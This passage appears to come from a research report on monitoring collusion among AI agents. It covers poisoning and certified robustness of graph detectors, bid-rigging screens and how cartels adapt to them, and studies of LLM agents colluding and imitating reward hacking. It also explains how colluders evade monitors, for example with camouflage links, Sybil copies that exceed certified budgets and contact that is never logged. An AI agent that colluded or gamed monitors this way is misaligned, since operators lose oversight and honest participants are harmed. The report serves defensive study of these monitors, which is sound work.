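| 12 | 628 | 200 | 6% |
| 24 | 1,970 | 200 | 23% |

After 24 weeks, the frozen baseline limits a colluder to about a tenth of what the weekly baseline would allow. But it also produces about 2,300 false alarms a week on a platform with 9,980 honest agents, while the weekly baseline would keep the false alarm rate below 4%.

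A compromise is to keep the frozen baseline but scale it by the median agent's growth on the platform. The limit after 24 weeks would then be 322, and the false alarm rate would stay at 1%. Twenty colluders among 10,000 agents can hardly move the median. An operator running thousands of copies of an agent could, so the monitor should count each owner only once in the median, as far as it can identify owners. Honest agents whose business grows much faster than the platform would still trigger alarms.

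A frozen reference includes any collusion already under way when it was recorded, so that collusion counts as normal. Comparing agents with others that do similar work might reveal it, unless collusion is common in that line of work.

Real monitors also receive late corrections, which the poisoning experiments leave out. Investigators may confirm a ring months after it began. An operator that has kept the raw record can then remove the ring's interactions, retrain the model and rebuild every agent's memory by replaying the remaining interactions. The operator can also run an old version of the model alongside the current one and review agents that only the old version flags. Some will be honest agents whose work has changed, but others may be colluding in ways the newer model has learned to treat as normal.

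## Certified robustness: what a guarantee covers

The evidence for defences such as T-SHIELD is experimental, and an experiment can show only that a defence survived the attacks tried against it. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) collected 49 published defences for GNNs, almost none of which had been tested against an attack designed for it. They chose seven that represent the main approaches and built an attack for each. Under these attacks, the defences were on average 40% less robust than in the usual tests, which reuse attacks designed for an undefended model. When the attacks targeted the whole test set, almost half of the seven did worse than an undefended GNN.

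One of the seven defences deletes links between nodes whose features differ. An attacker who knows this can use only links between similar nodes, and the researchers had a first working attack in about half an hour. They took three days to break another defence, which simplifies the graph before the GNN processes it, but changing 2% of the links then cut its accuracy to below 24% on Cora-ML, a network of research papers sorted by topic.

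An attack gives only an upper limit on a detector's robustness, because a better attack may exist, while a certificate proves a lower limit that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing, the older way to get such a proof, runs a detector on many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes the most common answer. *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies it to community detection, the search for tight clusters that GroupGuard also uses. In each copy, every pair of nodes has a small chance of gaining a link if it has none, or losing the link it has. If a chosen set of nodes stays in one community in a large enough share of the copies, that answer is guaranteed to stay the same when up to $L$ links are changed. The proof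 works for any community-detection algorithm.

The amount of noise is hard to choose. Suppose each pair has a 1% chance of being flipped, and a detector goes wrong only when G and C are linked. Noise adds that link in 1% of the copies, so the detector is right in the other 99%. If G really does contact C, the link appears in 99% of the copies, and the detector is wrong in that 99%. A 99% majority is therefore too small to guarantee the answer against even one changed link. By the formula that Jia and colleagues derive, the detector has to be right in about 99.5% of the copies for that guarantee.

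With 30% noise, a share of about 79% would be enough, but the graph would be unrecognisable. Even 1% noise would add about 500,000 false links among 10,000 agents. If each agent had 20 contacts, that would be five times the number of real links. The method also estimates the winning share from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

### Guarantees from voting

Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, avoid both the noise and the sampling. Their method splits the graph and lets the detector vote:

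1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns text into a seemingly random number, assigns each link to one of $S$ parts, based on the names of the two agents it connects.
2. Each part contains all the agents but only its own links.
3. The GNN judges an agent separately in each part, which gives $S$ votes.
4. The verdict with the most votes wins.

An added or deleted link affects only the part it belongs to, and so at most one vote. A vote that switches sides narrows the lead by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the number of changes that the verdict is sure to survive is

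$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

rounded down to a whole number. Here $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 60 parts vote on G, 41 for "colluding" and 19 for "honest", and ties go to "honest". The lead is 22, so $M$ is (22 − 1)/2 rounded down, or 10. After ten switched votes the count is 31 to 29, and G is still flagged. An eleventh would tie the vote at 30 to 30, and G would be labeled "honest". G's camouflage messages to C and D could switch at most two votes.

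This holds with certainty for any GNN, even if the attacker knows everything about it. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for structured data in general, provided that the part an item belongs to doesn't depend on any other item the attacker could change. Otherwise, one false link could move many others to different parts.

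Voting is also much faster than smoothing. On PubMed, a network of 19,717 medical papers, AGNNCert's test took 45 seconds, while a smoothing method that used 50,000 noisy copies of the graph took 17 hours.

AGNNCert protects a detector that has finished training. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) extends the vote to poisoning with PGNNCert. This method trains a separate classifier on each part, so a false link in the training data can spoil only one classifier. The formula for $M$ stays the same.

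### Splitting by link or by agent

If each added link counts as one change, a single new account with ten links uses up a budget of ten changes. The gangs that MonTi simulated on news data added an average of 52 nodes and 2,356 links.

Both methods therefore offer a second way to split the graph. This split replaces each link with two opposite arrows and puts all of an agent's outgoing arrows in the same part, chosen by hashing the agent's name. A GNN passes information along the arrows, so a new agent can influence others only in its own part, however many links it has. Under this split, MonTi's additions would count as 52 changes. The table gives the maximum number of votes on another agent that each change can alter, if there are enough parts.

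| Change | Split by link | Split by agent, detector already trained | Split by agent, training data changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link between existing agents | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One new agent with 300 links | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| An agent with 300 links takes a new name | 600 | 2 | 2 |

When training data is poisoned, a link between existing agents counts twice because its two directed edges can fall into different parts of the data, and a separate classifier is trained on each part. Renaming an agent counts as deleting one agent and adding another.

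Splitting by agent limits how much an accomplice can help G, but not how much G can help itself. If G writes to 1,000 existing agents, the arrows from those agents to G fall into every part, and each link counts as a separate change.

G can also alter its own features, such as its average payment. The proofs limit how much a changed agent can affect the verdicts on other agents. But every vote on G uses G's features, so changing them could switch all 60 votes. Li and Wang give the example of fake users who edit their profiles to escape detection. Their guarantee protects the verdict on such a user from edits to other accounts' profiles, but not from edits to the user's own profile.

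### Certified accuracy at different budgets

Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that a detector classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly after a given number of changes. The table shows PGNNCert's results on two binary tasks in which the detector classifies a whole protein from the graph of its structure.

| Changed links | DD, split by link | DD, split by node | Proteins, split by link | Proteins, split by node |
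|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 77% | 74% | 78% |
| 5 | 58% | 34% | 52% | 47% |
| 10 | 33% | 1% | 26% | 10% |
| 15 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These results are better than those of bagging, an older voting method that could no longer certify anything at ten changes. But by ten changes, PGNNCert guarantees less accuracy than a rule that always chooses the more common of two classes, which is right at least half the time and unaffected by changes to the graph.

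The comparison is even less favourable when colluders are rare. If 20 of 10,000 agents collude, a monitor that never flags anyone is 99.8% accurate, and it would keep that accuracy at any budget. A more useful measure for an operator is the share of colluders that a monitor provably still catches. None of these tests used data on fraud or collusion, so they don't provide it.

Certified budgets are larger when the task is to classify single nodes in a large graph. On Cora-ML, PGNNCert with 60 parts classified 67.5% of papers correctly and guaranteed that 58.8% would stay correctly classified after 25 changes. A well-known poisoning attack with 40 changes reduced its accuracy only to 66.1%, so a detector may stay accurate well beyond its certified budget. Li and Wang report that AGNNCert had a certified accuracy of about 70% at 200 changes, its largest budget on such tasks.

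A larger budget requires more parts, because changing about half of the votes can overturn even a unanimous result. Using more parts lowers accuracy and takes more time. With AGNNCert's standard settings, accuracy fell from 86% to 81% on PubMed and from 81% to 76% on a network of products bought together. On a network of 2.4 million products, splitting it into 80 parts lowered accuracy from 72% to 68% and increased testing time from about one second to 107 seconds.

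### How little each vote sees

A budget of 200 changes needs at least 400 parts. Cora-ML has only 8,416 links, so each part would have about 21 links for 2,995 papers. The table shows the share of votes in which a node with an average number of links would have any link at all, calculated from the sizes of the graphs.

| Graph | Links per node | Votes with a link, 60 parts | Votes with a link, 400 parts |
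|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer (papers) | 2.8 | 5% | 0.7% |
| PubMed (papers) | 4.5 | 7% | 1% |
| Cora-ML (papers) | 5.6 | 9% | 1% |
| Amazon-C (products) | 71.5 | 70% | 16% |

When a part contains none of a node's contacts, the classifier votes using only the node's own features. AGNNCert uses the same classifier for every vote, so these votes are all identical. If an agent has six contacts on a platform split into 400 parts, at least 394 votes ignore its contacts. If those votes are "honest", the verdict is "honest" whatever the contacts look like, and it will survive more than 190 changes. The guarantee is true, but mostly because the detector has stopped using the graph.

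Gosch and colleagues make the same criticism of splitting in general. On Cora-ML, they found that splitting the graph into more than 50 parts leaves almost no links within each part. The classifiers then do no better than a network that ignores links, which needs no certificate against changes to links.

This is a more serious problem for a collusion monitor than for a classifier that sorts papers by topic, because much of the evidence of collusion lies in combinations of links. With 60 parts, the chance that all three links in the payment cycle from F to G to H and back fall into the same part is 1 in 3,600, so almost certainly no vote would be based on the whole cycle. Ten colluders who all contact each other have 45 links, an average of less than one per part. On a platform where agents have hundreds of contacts, each part would contain more links, but cycles and rings would be broken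 up just as thoroughly.

Gosch and colleagues propose a remedy called ST-GPA, which predicts the missing links within each part and adds them before training. The predictions for each part use only that part's links, so a false link can still corrupt at most one vote. ST-GPA gave stronger guarantees on several benchmarks while keeping accuracy competitive. In a collusion monitor, however, a predicted link is a guess about who might be in contact. Adding such links could recover missing connections in a real ring, or make honest agents with similar features look like one. An operator would find it hard to justify suspending an agent over contacts that never took place.

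### False labels

Colluders can also corrupt the labels a detector learns from, for instance by jointly reporting an honest rival or by winning an appeal they should have lost. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single false label was enough to cut a GNN's accuracy by 50% on one small social network.

One certification method calculates the worst that a given number of false training labels can do. Normally this would mean retraining the network for every possible combination of false labels. But a very wide neural network, trained in a certain way, behaves like a support vector machine, a simpler classifier whose training has an exact mathematical solution. The method can therefore combine the attacker's choice of labels and the retraining into one optimisation problem that a standard solver can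 handle. The answer is exact for an infinitely wide network and very likely to hold for a wide finite one.

On a version of Cora-ML with two topics and 20 labelled papers, at least 86% of a standard GNN's predictions stayed the same with one false label, 56% with two, 44% with four or five, and 8% with ten. The researchers can't yet explain why the figure levels off in the middle.

These percentages assume that the attacker must use one set of false labels against all the predictions. The guarantee is much weaker against an attacker who targets only one prediction, such as a ring that needs to clear one important member. With four false labels, no prediction by any of the GNNs was safe from such an attack.

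The calculation takes about four hours on average and can take up to three days. Sabanayagam and colleagues say it is limited to graphs up to about the size of Cora-ML.

Splitting the labels among voters is faster, but it needs many labels. With 80 parts, accuracy on Cora-ML fell to about 40%, compared with 79% without splitting. Suppose a platform has confirmed 20 colluders and divides them among 60 parts. At least 40 classifiers would have no example of collusion to train on and would presumably always vote "honest". The monitor would then flag nobody, and the guarantee would apply to those wrong verdicts as well as the correct ones. ST-GPA also adds predicted labels, but it derives them from the labels a part already has, so it couldn't supply a class that the part lacks.

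### Colluders who were there from the start

Most descriptions of these certificates start with a clean graph that an attacker then changes, but an operator can also compute a certificate from a graph that already contains colluders. If the vote on G tolerates ten changes, removing any ten links that the ring added as camouflage would not change the verdict. If the ring has maintained 50 such links since its first day, the certificate does not cover removing them all.

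The guarantee protects a wrong verdict as much as a right one. Suppose the vote on G had gone 41 to 19 for "honest". With ties going to "honest", that verdict survives 11 changes. If a site owner later handed over logs that revealed ten more contacts between G and the ring, adding them to the graph would provably not change the verdict. When G really is honest, the same guarantee limits how easily rivals can frame G by linking suspicious accounts to it.

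The budget counts changes without regard to how easily the ring can make them. A unanimous vote of 60 tolerates 29 changes, so a ring could void the guarantee by adding 30 easily made copies of an agent. The detector might still catch the ring, but it would no longer be guaranteed to. A certified budget of 25 poisoned links is also far smaller than the 15,700 that T-SPEAR added to the Wikipedia data at a 10% budget. As with Sybils, counting only payments to independent sellers would make the budget harder to exceed.

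The budget of allowed link changes also does not limit harm. One link can stand for a payment of any size, and a ring may do all its damage through links it never needs to change. FRAUDAR's bound is more useful here because it limits how many fake reviews a ring can post undetected.

Contacts that nobody logs don't count as changes, so a certificate computed on the logs of OpenAI's own collaboration tool would have remained valid no matter how much the agents wrote to each other on DSEwiki.

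### Temporal graphs and whole groups

No published certificate appears to cover a detector that learns from a temporal graph, such as TGN. The nearest result is a small test by Sabanayagam and colleagues in which new nodes joined the graph after training, and the guarantees were about as strong as on a fixed graph. The researchers leave graphs whose links change frequently to future work. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026), a survey of twelve fields, concludes that temporal graphs are also harder for GNNs in general.

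The voting proof could probably be extended to them, since the theorem by Gosch and colleagues doesn't depend on what kind of data the parts contain. An operator could put all the payments an agent sends, with their times, into one part. That would preserve the timing of each agent's payments, but the payments in a cycle would still usually end up in different parts.

There also seems to be no certificate for the verdict that a particular group is colluding. The smoothing proof by Jia and colleagues comes closest, since it can guarantee that, despite a limited number of changed links, F, G and H stay in the same community or agents in different communities stay separate. But being in the same community doesn't show that agents are colluding, because an honest project team is also a community.

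Other certificates cover many agents at once without judging them as a group. This matters because a ring has to use one budget to hide all its members, and a reviewer who finds one of them can follow its links to the rest. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who adds new nodes equal to 5% of the graph. On Citeseer, certifying each node separately guaranteed none of the verdicts, while taking into account that the same added nodes had to mislead every target guaranteed 81.2% of them.

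A reviewer also needs to know which links led to a verdict, and an attacker can sometimes change that explanation without changing the verdict. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents XGNNCert, which uses voting to protect both. On one set of test graphs, the correct explanation had five links, and the method guaranteed that at least two of them would still appear after an average of 6.2 changes. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't delete the links in the correct explanation. That assumption is reasonable for past payments on a ledger that agents can't edit, but colluding agents can still stop making new payments.

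## Bidding cartels and tests designed for rivals who adapt

A certificate limits what a ring can achieve by changing links, but some rings leave no links to record. Firms that rig bids can agree in private, and an authority may see only the prices they submit. Competition economists have therefore built tests that use outcomes alone and have studied what happens when a cartel learns how a test works.

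### How a cartel passes ordinary screens

In a typical public tender, each firm submits one sealed bid and the lowest bid wins the contract at that price. The government also sets a reserve price, the most it will pay. A cartel chooses the winner in advance, and its other members submit higher cover bids to make the auction look competitive. Authorities in Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom run statistical screens on bids to find cartels.

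*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Swiss authority used two screens to open an investigation of construction firms. The first divides the standard deviation of the bids by their mean. A low value is suspicious because the bids are unusually close together. The second divides the winner's margin by the standard deviation of the losing bids. A high value is suspicious because the losing bids are close to each other but far from the winning bid. The table applies both screens to a made-up cartel of five firms facing a reserve price of 100.

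| Bids | Spread of all bids | Winner's margin, relative to the spread of losing bids |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 90.5, 91, 91.5, 92 | 0.9% | 0.8 |
| 90, 94, 95, 96, 97 | 2.9% | 3.1 |
| 90, 91, 94, 96, 98 | 3.6% | 0.3 |

The first set of bids looks suspicious on the first screen. Raising the cover bids fixes that but leaves the winning bid far below the others. Moving one cover bid back towards 90 fixes both problems. The cartel collects 90 every time, so it loses no money by adjusting the cover bids to pass.

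Honest firms can fail ordinary screens too. Cartels often take turns winning, but *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) points out that competing firms may also appear to take turns, because a firm that has just won a lot of work may face higher costs on the next job.

### How a screen can strengthen a cartel

Suppose two firms with no costs share contracts at a price of 100, so each earns an average of 50 per auction. Each firm values profit in the next auction at only 40% of profit now. Sharing forever is worth 50 + 20 + 8 and so on, or about 83 in total, to each firm. A firm that undercuts its partner once earns almost 100, even if the price then falls to zero for good, so the cartel can't last.

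Now an authority announces that it will investigate both firms if the price suddenly drops. A firm that undercuts its partner starts a price war, which triggers the investigation. Ortner and colleagues show that with a large enough penalty, neither firm undercuts the other, at least until the authority has run its test, so the screen creates a cartel that could not have existed without it.

A platform for AI agents could make the same mistake by suspending every member of a suspicious group. Colluding agents could then threaten to expose any member that tried to leave.

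### Bids that no competitive firm would make

In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) test whether any costs, and any information the firms might have had about each other, could make the observed bids competitive. They call a firm competitive if each of its bids maximises its expected profit from that auction, given what it knows.

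Let $b$ be a firm's bid, $c$ its cost and $D(0)$ its chance of winning. If it raised the bid by a share $\rho$, its chance would be $D(\rho)$. A competitive firm can't expect to gain from the higher bid:

$$(b-c)\,D(0) \ge \big((1+\rho)b-c\big)\,D(\rho)$$

Collecting the terms in $b$ and $c$ gives

$$b\,\big[D(0)-(1+\rho)D(\rho)\big] \ge c\,\big[D(0)-D(\rho)\big]$$

A higher bid never wins more often and costs are never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero. Therefore

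$$D(0) \ge (1+\rho)\,D(\rho)$$

The cost has dropped out, so the authority doesn't need to know it. From published bids, the authority can count how many auctions the firm won and how many it would still have won with higher bids.

For example, suppose a contractor bids 100 in each of 400 auctions and wins 100 of them, and would still have won 99 if it had bid 102 each time. The higher bid would have raised its revenue from 10,000 to 10,098 and left it with one fewer project to build, so its profit would have been higher whatever its costs. Bidding 100 is consistent with competition only if bidding 102 would have lost the contractor at least two contracts.

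The test can also estimate how widespread the problem is. In a supplement to the paper, Chassang and colleagues derive the largest share of bids that could be competitive. Without a margin for sampling error or a limit on profit margins, it is

$$1-\frac{(1+\rho)D(\rho)-D(0)}{\rho} = 1-\frac{1.02 \times 0.2475-0.25}{0.02} = 0.88$$

At least 12% of the contractor's bids would then be uncompetitive.

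However, 100 wins are too few to rule out chance. If a competitive firm stood to lose just under 2% of its wins and the auctions were independent, it would lose at most one of the 100 about 41% of the time. With 1,000 wins, it would lose at most ten only about 1% of the time. Few firms have such long records. In the Japanese city auctions that Chassang and colleagues studied, the average firm bid 23 times and won three contracts. An authority can pool the bids of many firms, but a failed test then points to an industry or region, not to particular members of a ring.

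### Missing bids in Japan

The researchers examined about 7,100 city auctions from 2004 to 2018 and 78,000 national ones from 2001 to 2006. In both datasets, surprisingly few losing bids fell just above the winning bid, so winners could have bid slightly higher with little risk of losing.

Rounding doesn't explain these missing bids. When the researchers removed the lowest bid from each auction and compared the rest, the gap disappeared. The gap was also much weaker among bids below 80% of the reserve price than among those above 90%, as one would expect if cartels caused it by keeping prices high.

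The strongest evidence comes from four groups of firms that Japan's competition authority accused of rigging bids in the national auctions. In three of them, the gap disappeared after the authority began to investigate. It persisted in the fourth, suppliers of pre-stressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

Lowering bids would also have been tempting. Half of the losing bids in the city auctions exceeded the winning bid by less than 2% of the reserve price, and a firm that lowered its bids by 2% would have won about four and a half times as often. Whether this would have raised its profits depends on its profit margin, so the test for lower bids requires an assumption about costs that the test for higher bids does not.

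Cartels may have created the gap to avoid screens that look for closely spaced bids, though the gap makes them fail a different test. Ortner and colleagues find the gap in about 400 auctions in the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had also found signs of collusion. They call this only suggestive evidence of adaptation, because a mediator who coordinates a cartel's bids could produce the same pattern.

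### What a safe test guarantees

Ortner and colleagues call a test safe if a competitive firm's chance of passing approaches 100% as the record grows, even when its rivals collude. A cartel can't use such a test to threaten its members, because a firm that leaves can bid competitively and expect to pass. They prove that, as the record and the time before the test both grow, safe tests don't enable any new form of collusion.

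The theorem assumes that winning one contract doesn't change a firm's costs for the next. A firm that runs short of workers or learns on the job might violate this. The proof also assumes that firms bid repeatedly and learn each other's past bids, that they choose from a finite set of bids, and that the penalty for failing the test doesn't grow too quickly as the test date moves further away.

An authority can flag firms that fail either of two safe tests, and the combined test is still safe. This lets it look for bids that are too close together and for missing bids at the same time. It can also start with an easy-to-run but unsafe screen, as long as it flags only firms that then fail a safe test.

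A safe test may not reduce the profits of every cartel that adapts to it. Ortner and colleagues prove a loss of profit only for an example in which two identical firms pay a small cost to prepare each bid and the government cancels any auction that attracts only one bidder. Without a test, both firms bid the reserve price. A test for close bids forces them to lower the winning bid in some auctions, which can make the whole cartel collapse, but the proof covers only firms that were barely patient enough to collude without the test.

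Passing the test can cost a cartel little. Suppose that preparing a bid costs 3% of the reserve price, and that a firm fails if, in more than 20% of auctions, its lowest rival ties with it or undercuts it by less than 0.5% of the reserve price. By the formula in the proof, the average winning bid of a cartel that passes can't exceed 99.7% of the reserve price, and a profitable cartel could easily afford to give up that 0.3%.

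The theory also predicts that any surviving cartel will adapt until it nearly always passes a safe test, so a lack of alarms is weak evidence that a market is competitive.

### Colluders who were told how the test works

In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) explained a test to suspected cartel members and observed how they responded. The firms bid for Japanese public works in auctions that score each offer by its quality divided by its price. When two competitive offers nearly tie, either is equally likely to win, so narrow winners and narrow losers should bid the same price on average. A cartel can break this pattern when it picks a low-quality firm to win. That firm has to bid a low price, while a high-quality partner can lose narrowly at a much higher one.

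The researchers tested more than 4,000 firms and selected 240 whose bids looked clearly uncompetitive. They estimate that fewer than 2% of these were false alarms. In February 2019 they mailed 107 of the firms letters that explained the test and included charts of each firm's own bids.

Before the letters, narrow losers in this group asked for 2.0% more than the winners. Afterwards the difference was 0.3%, and the test could no longer reject competition. Among the firms that got no letter, the difference fell only from 1.9% to 1.4%. About 5% of the possible ways to assign the letters would produce a contrast this large by chance. A second, related test showed no clear effect.

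The winning bids stayed at about 95% of the reserve price, so the firms probably kept colluding. But more of the losing bids exceeded the reserve price, which made them invalid. Invalid bids get the lowest quality score, so they no longer come close to winning and drop out of the comparison.

The cartels seem to have passed the test without lowering their prices. Kawai and Nakabayashi argue that this left a different trace, because a firm that bids too high to win has in effect withdrawn, and authorities already treat it as a warning sign when qualified firms don't bid. Running several tests together would make it harder for cartels to adapt, but this experiment doesn't show that doing so would make collusion unprofitable.

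### Cartel detection with graphs

A graph neural network can learn from known cartels without a theory of how firms should bid. In *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025) use a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour instead of weighting them all equally. They give it the measures used in earlier screens, train it on some markets and test it on others. Its average accuracy was 91% across eight markets from Switzerland and the Japanese region of Okinawa, and 84% when they extended the test to 12 markets.

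These are good results for markets that the network hadn't seen, but accuracy alone doesn't give the false alarm rate. The drop also suggests that the network works less well when markets differ more, and a market of AI agents would probably differ even more. The known cartels had no chance to adapt to this detector. Like the fraud detectors that MonTi attacked, it might fail against a group that trained a surrogate. But unlike a robust screen, it can learn from patterns that could arise from competition but are more common in cartels.

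### Testing agents by what they achieve

The same approach suits AI agents, because an operator may be able to judge their choices without seeing how they communicated. In COLOSSEUM, Nakamura and colleagues set agents to schedule meetings, assign software tasks and transfer hospital patients. Besides the team's shortfall from the best joint solution, they measure who bears the loss. An agent's regret is how much more it could have gained by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed fixed. The coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus its members' average regret:

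$$\text{advantage} = \overline{\text{regret}}_{\text{outsiders}} - \overline{\text{regret}}_{\text{members}}$$

If P and Q could each have gained 1 point by switching tasks, while R could have gained 5 and S could have gained 3, the advantage of P and Q is 4 − 1 = 3.

The second measure can detect harm that does not show up in the total score. In the hospital task, some coalitions included the agent that controlled shared supplies and were told to favour themselves without lowering the total. The team's loss was no larger than in honest runs, but these coalitions usually did better than the other agents.

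Nakamura and colleagues also gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence that the channel had an effect, because 11 or more would rise about a third of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. When the agents were instructed to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of 19. A language model that read the conversations gave a clearly higher collusion score for 2 models without the instructions and for 15 with them. Across models, the conversation scores were almost unrelated to the advantage measured from the actions, so an operator would need both measures.

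COLOSSEUM assumes that the auditor already knows who is in the coalition. Without that knowledge, an auditor of a team of eight would have to consider 246 possible groups of two to seven agents, some of which will do well by chance. An interaction graph could narrow the search to agents that had contact, but it would miss groups that coordinated outside the recorded interactions.

A Cournot market provides a benchmark in a competitive setting. Each seller chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. Suppose two sellers have no costs and the price is 100 minus their combined sales. Each sells about 33 units and earns 1,111 if they compete, or sells 25 and earns 1,250 if they collude. But while one sells 25, the other could earn 1,406 by selling 37.5. Colluding sellers therefore both pass up a larger immediate profit, as the contractor did, and an operator that knows how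 demand works can detect this without reading their messages.

Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested ways to prevent language-model agents from colluding in such markets. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. A written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% when the researchers published and enforced a "governance graph", which lists the states an agent can be in, such as being under sanction, and what moves it from one to another, rather than recording contacts. However, a group that studied how the system recognises collusion might still find a way to avoid detection, as the Japanese contractors did.

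### Parallel behaviour, imitation and agreement

The main objection to all these tests is that parallel behaviour doesn't prove agreement, because tacit coordination can also keep prices high. Chassang and Kawai note that US law punishes conspiracies to fix prices but not tacit collusion, and that most legally usable evidence comes from cartel members who confess in return for leniency.

Some outcomes are hard to explain without a prior arrangement. In some Japanese auctions, all the bids exceeded a secret reserve price and the firms had to bid again. The lowest bidder in the first round was also the lowest in the second more than 95% of the time, even when the first round was nearly a tie. The second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time. If the firms had been competing, the two lowest bidders should have swapped places after a near tie about as often as the second-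 and third-lowest did.

Robust screens go beyond detecting parallel behaviour because they rule out every explanation in which firms maximise their profit in each auction. They do not rule out bad bidding, which is a more plausible explanation for AI agents than for experienced contractors. Copies of one model might all submit the same round number and fail a test for close bids without having coordinated. A test that rarely flags competitive firms may therefore still flag honest agents. An operator could check for this by running the same agents with no contact between them and measuring how often they fail. Idowu and colleagues add that it can be nearly impossible to prove whether an agent meant to coordinate or arrived at a profitable pattern by accident.

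Agents can also copy each other's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied agents that could cheat on their tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Imitation alone can produce a cluster of connected cheaters, which a graph-based monitor could easily mistake for collusion.

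A temporal graph can help somewhat in telling imitators from members of a ring, because an imitator has to see a cheat before copying it, whereas ring members may exchange messages before anyone cheats. But a ring can stagger its actions to look like imitation. A better check would be to hide one agent's work from its neighbours and see whether they still cheat. If they stop, the operator can prevent the problem by limiting what agents see of each other's work. If they continue, shared instructions or a hidden agreement becomes more likely.

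An operator can sometimes make collusion less profitable without proving that any agent colluded. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues that penalised pricing agents for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty rose, though such a rule would also punish an honest seller with high costs.

Another option is to change the auction so that collusion is harder. When Japan's public works ministry began to score the quality of offers, prices fell, although Chassang and Kawai argue that they would have risen under competition. The quality scores were hard to predict, so a cartel could no longer be sure that its chosen firm would win. Hiding the losing bids also helps, because cartel members can't check whether their partners kept to the plan. A marketplace for agents could hide losing bids and still keep them for its own tests,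 but outside researchers then couldn't look for missing bids.
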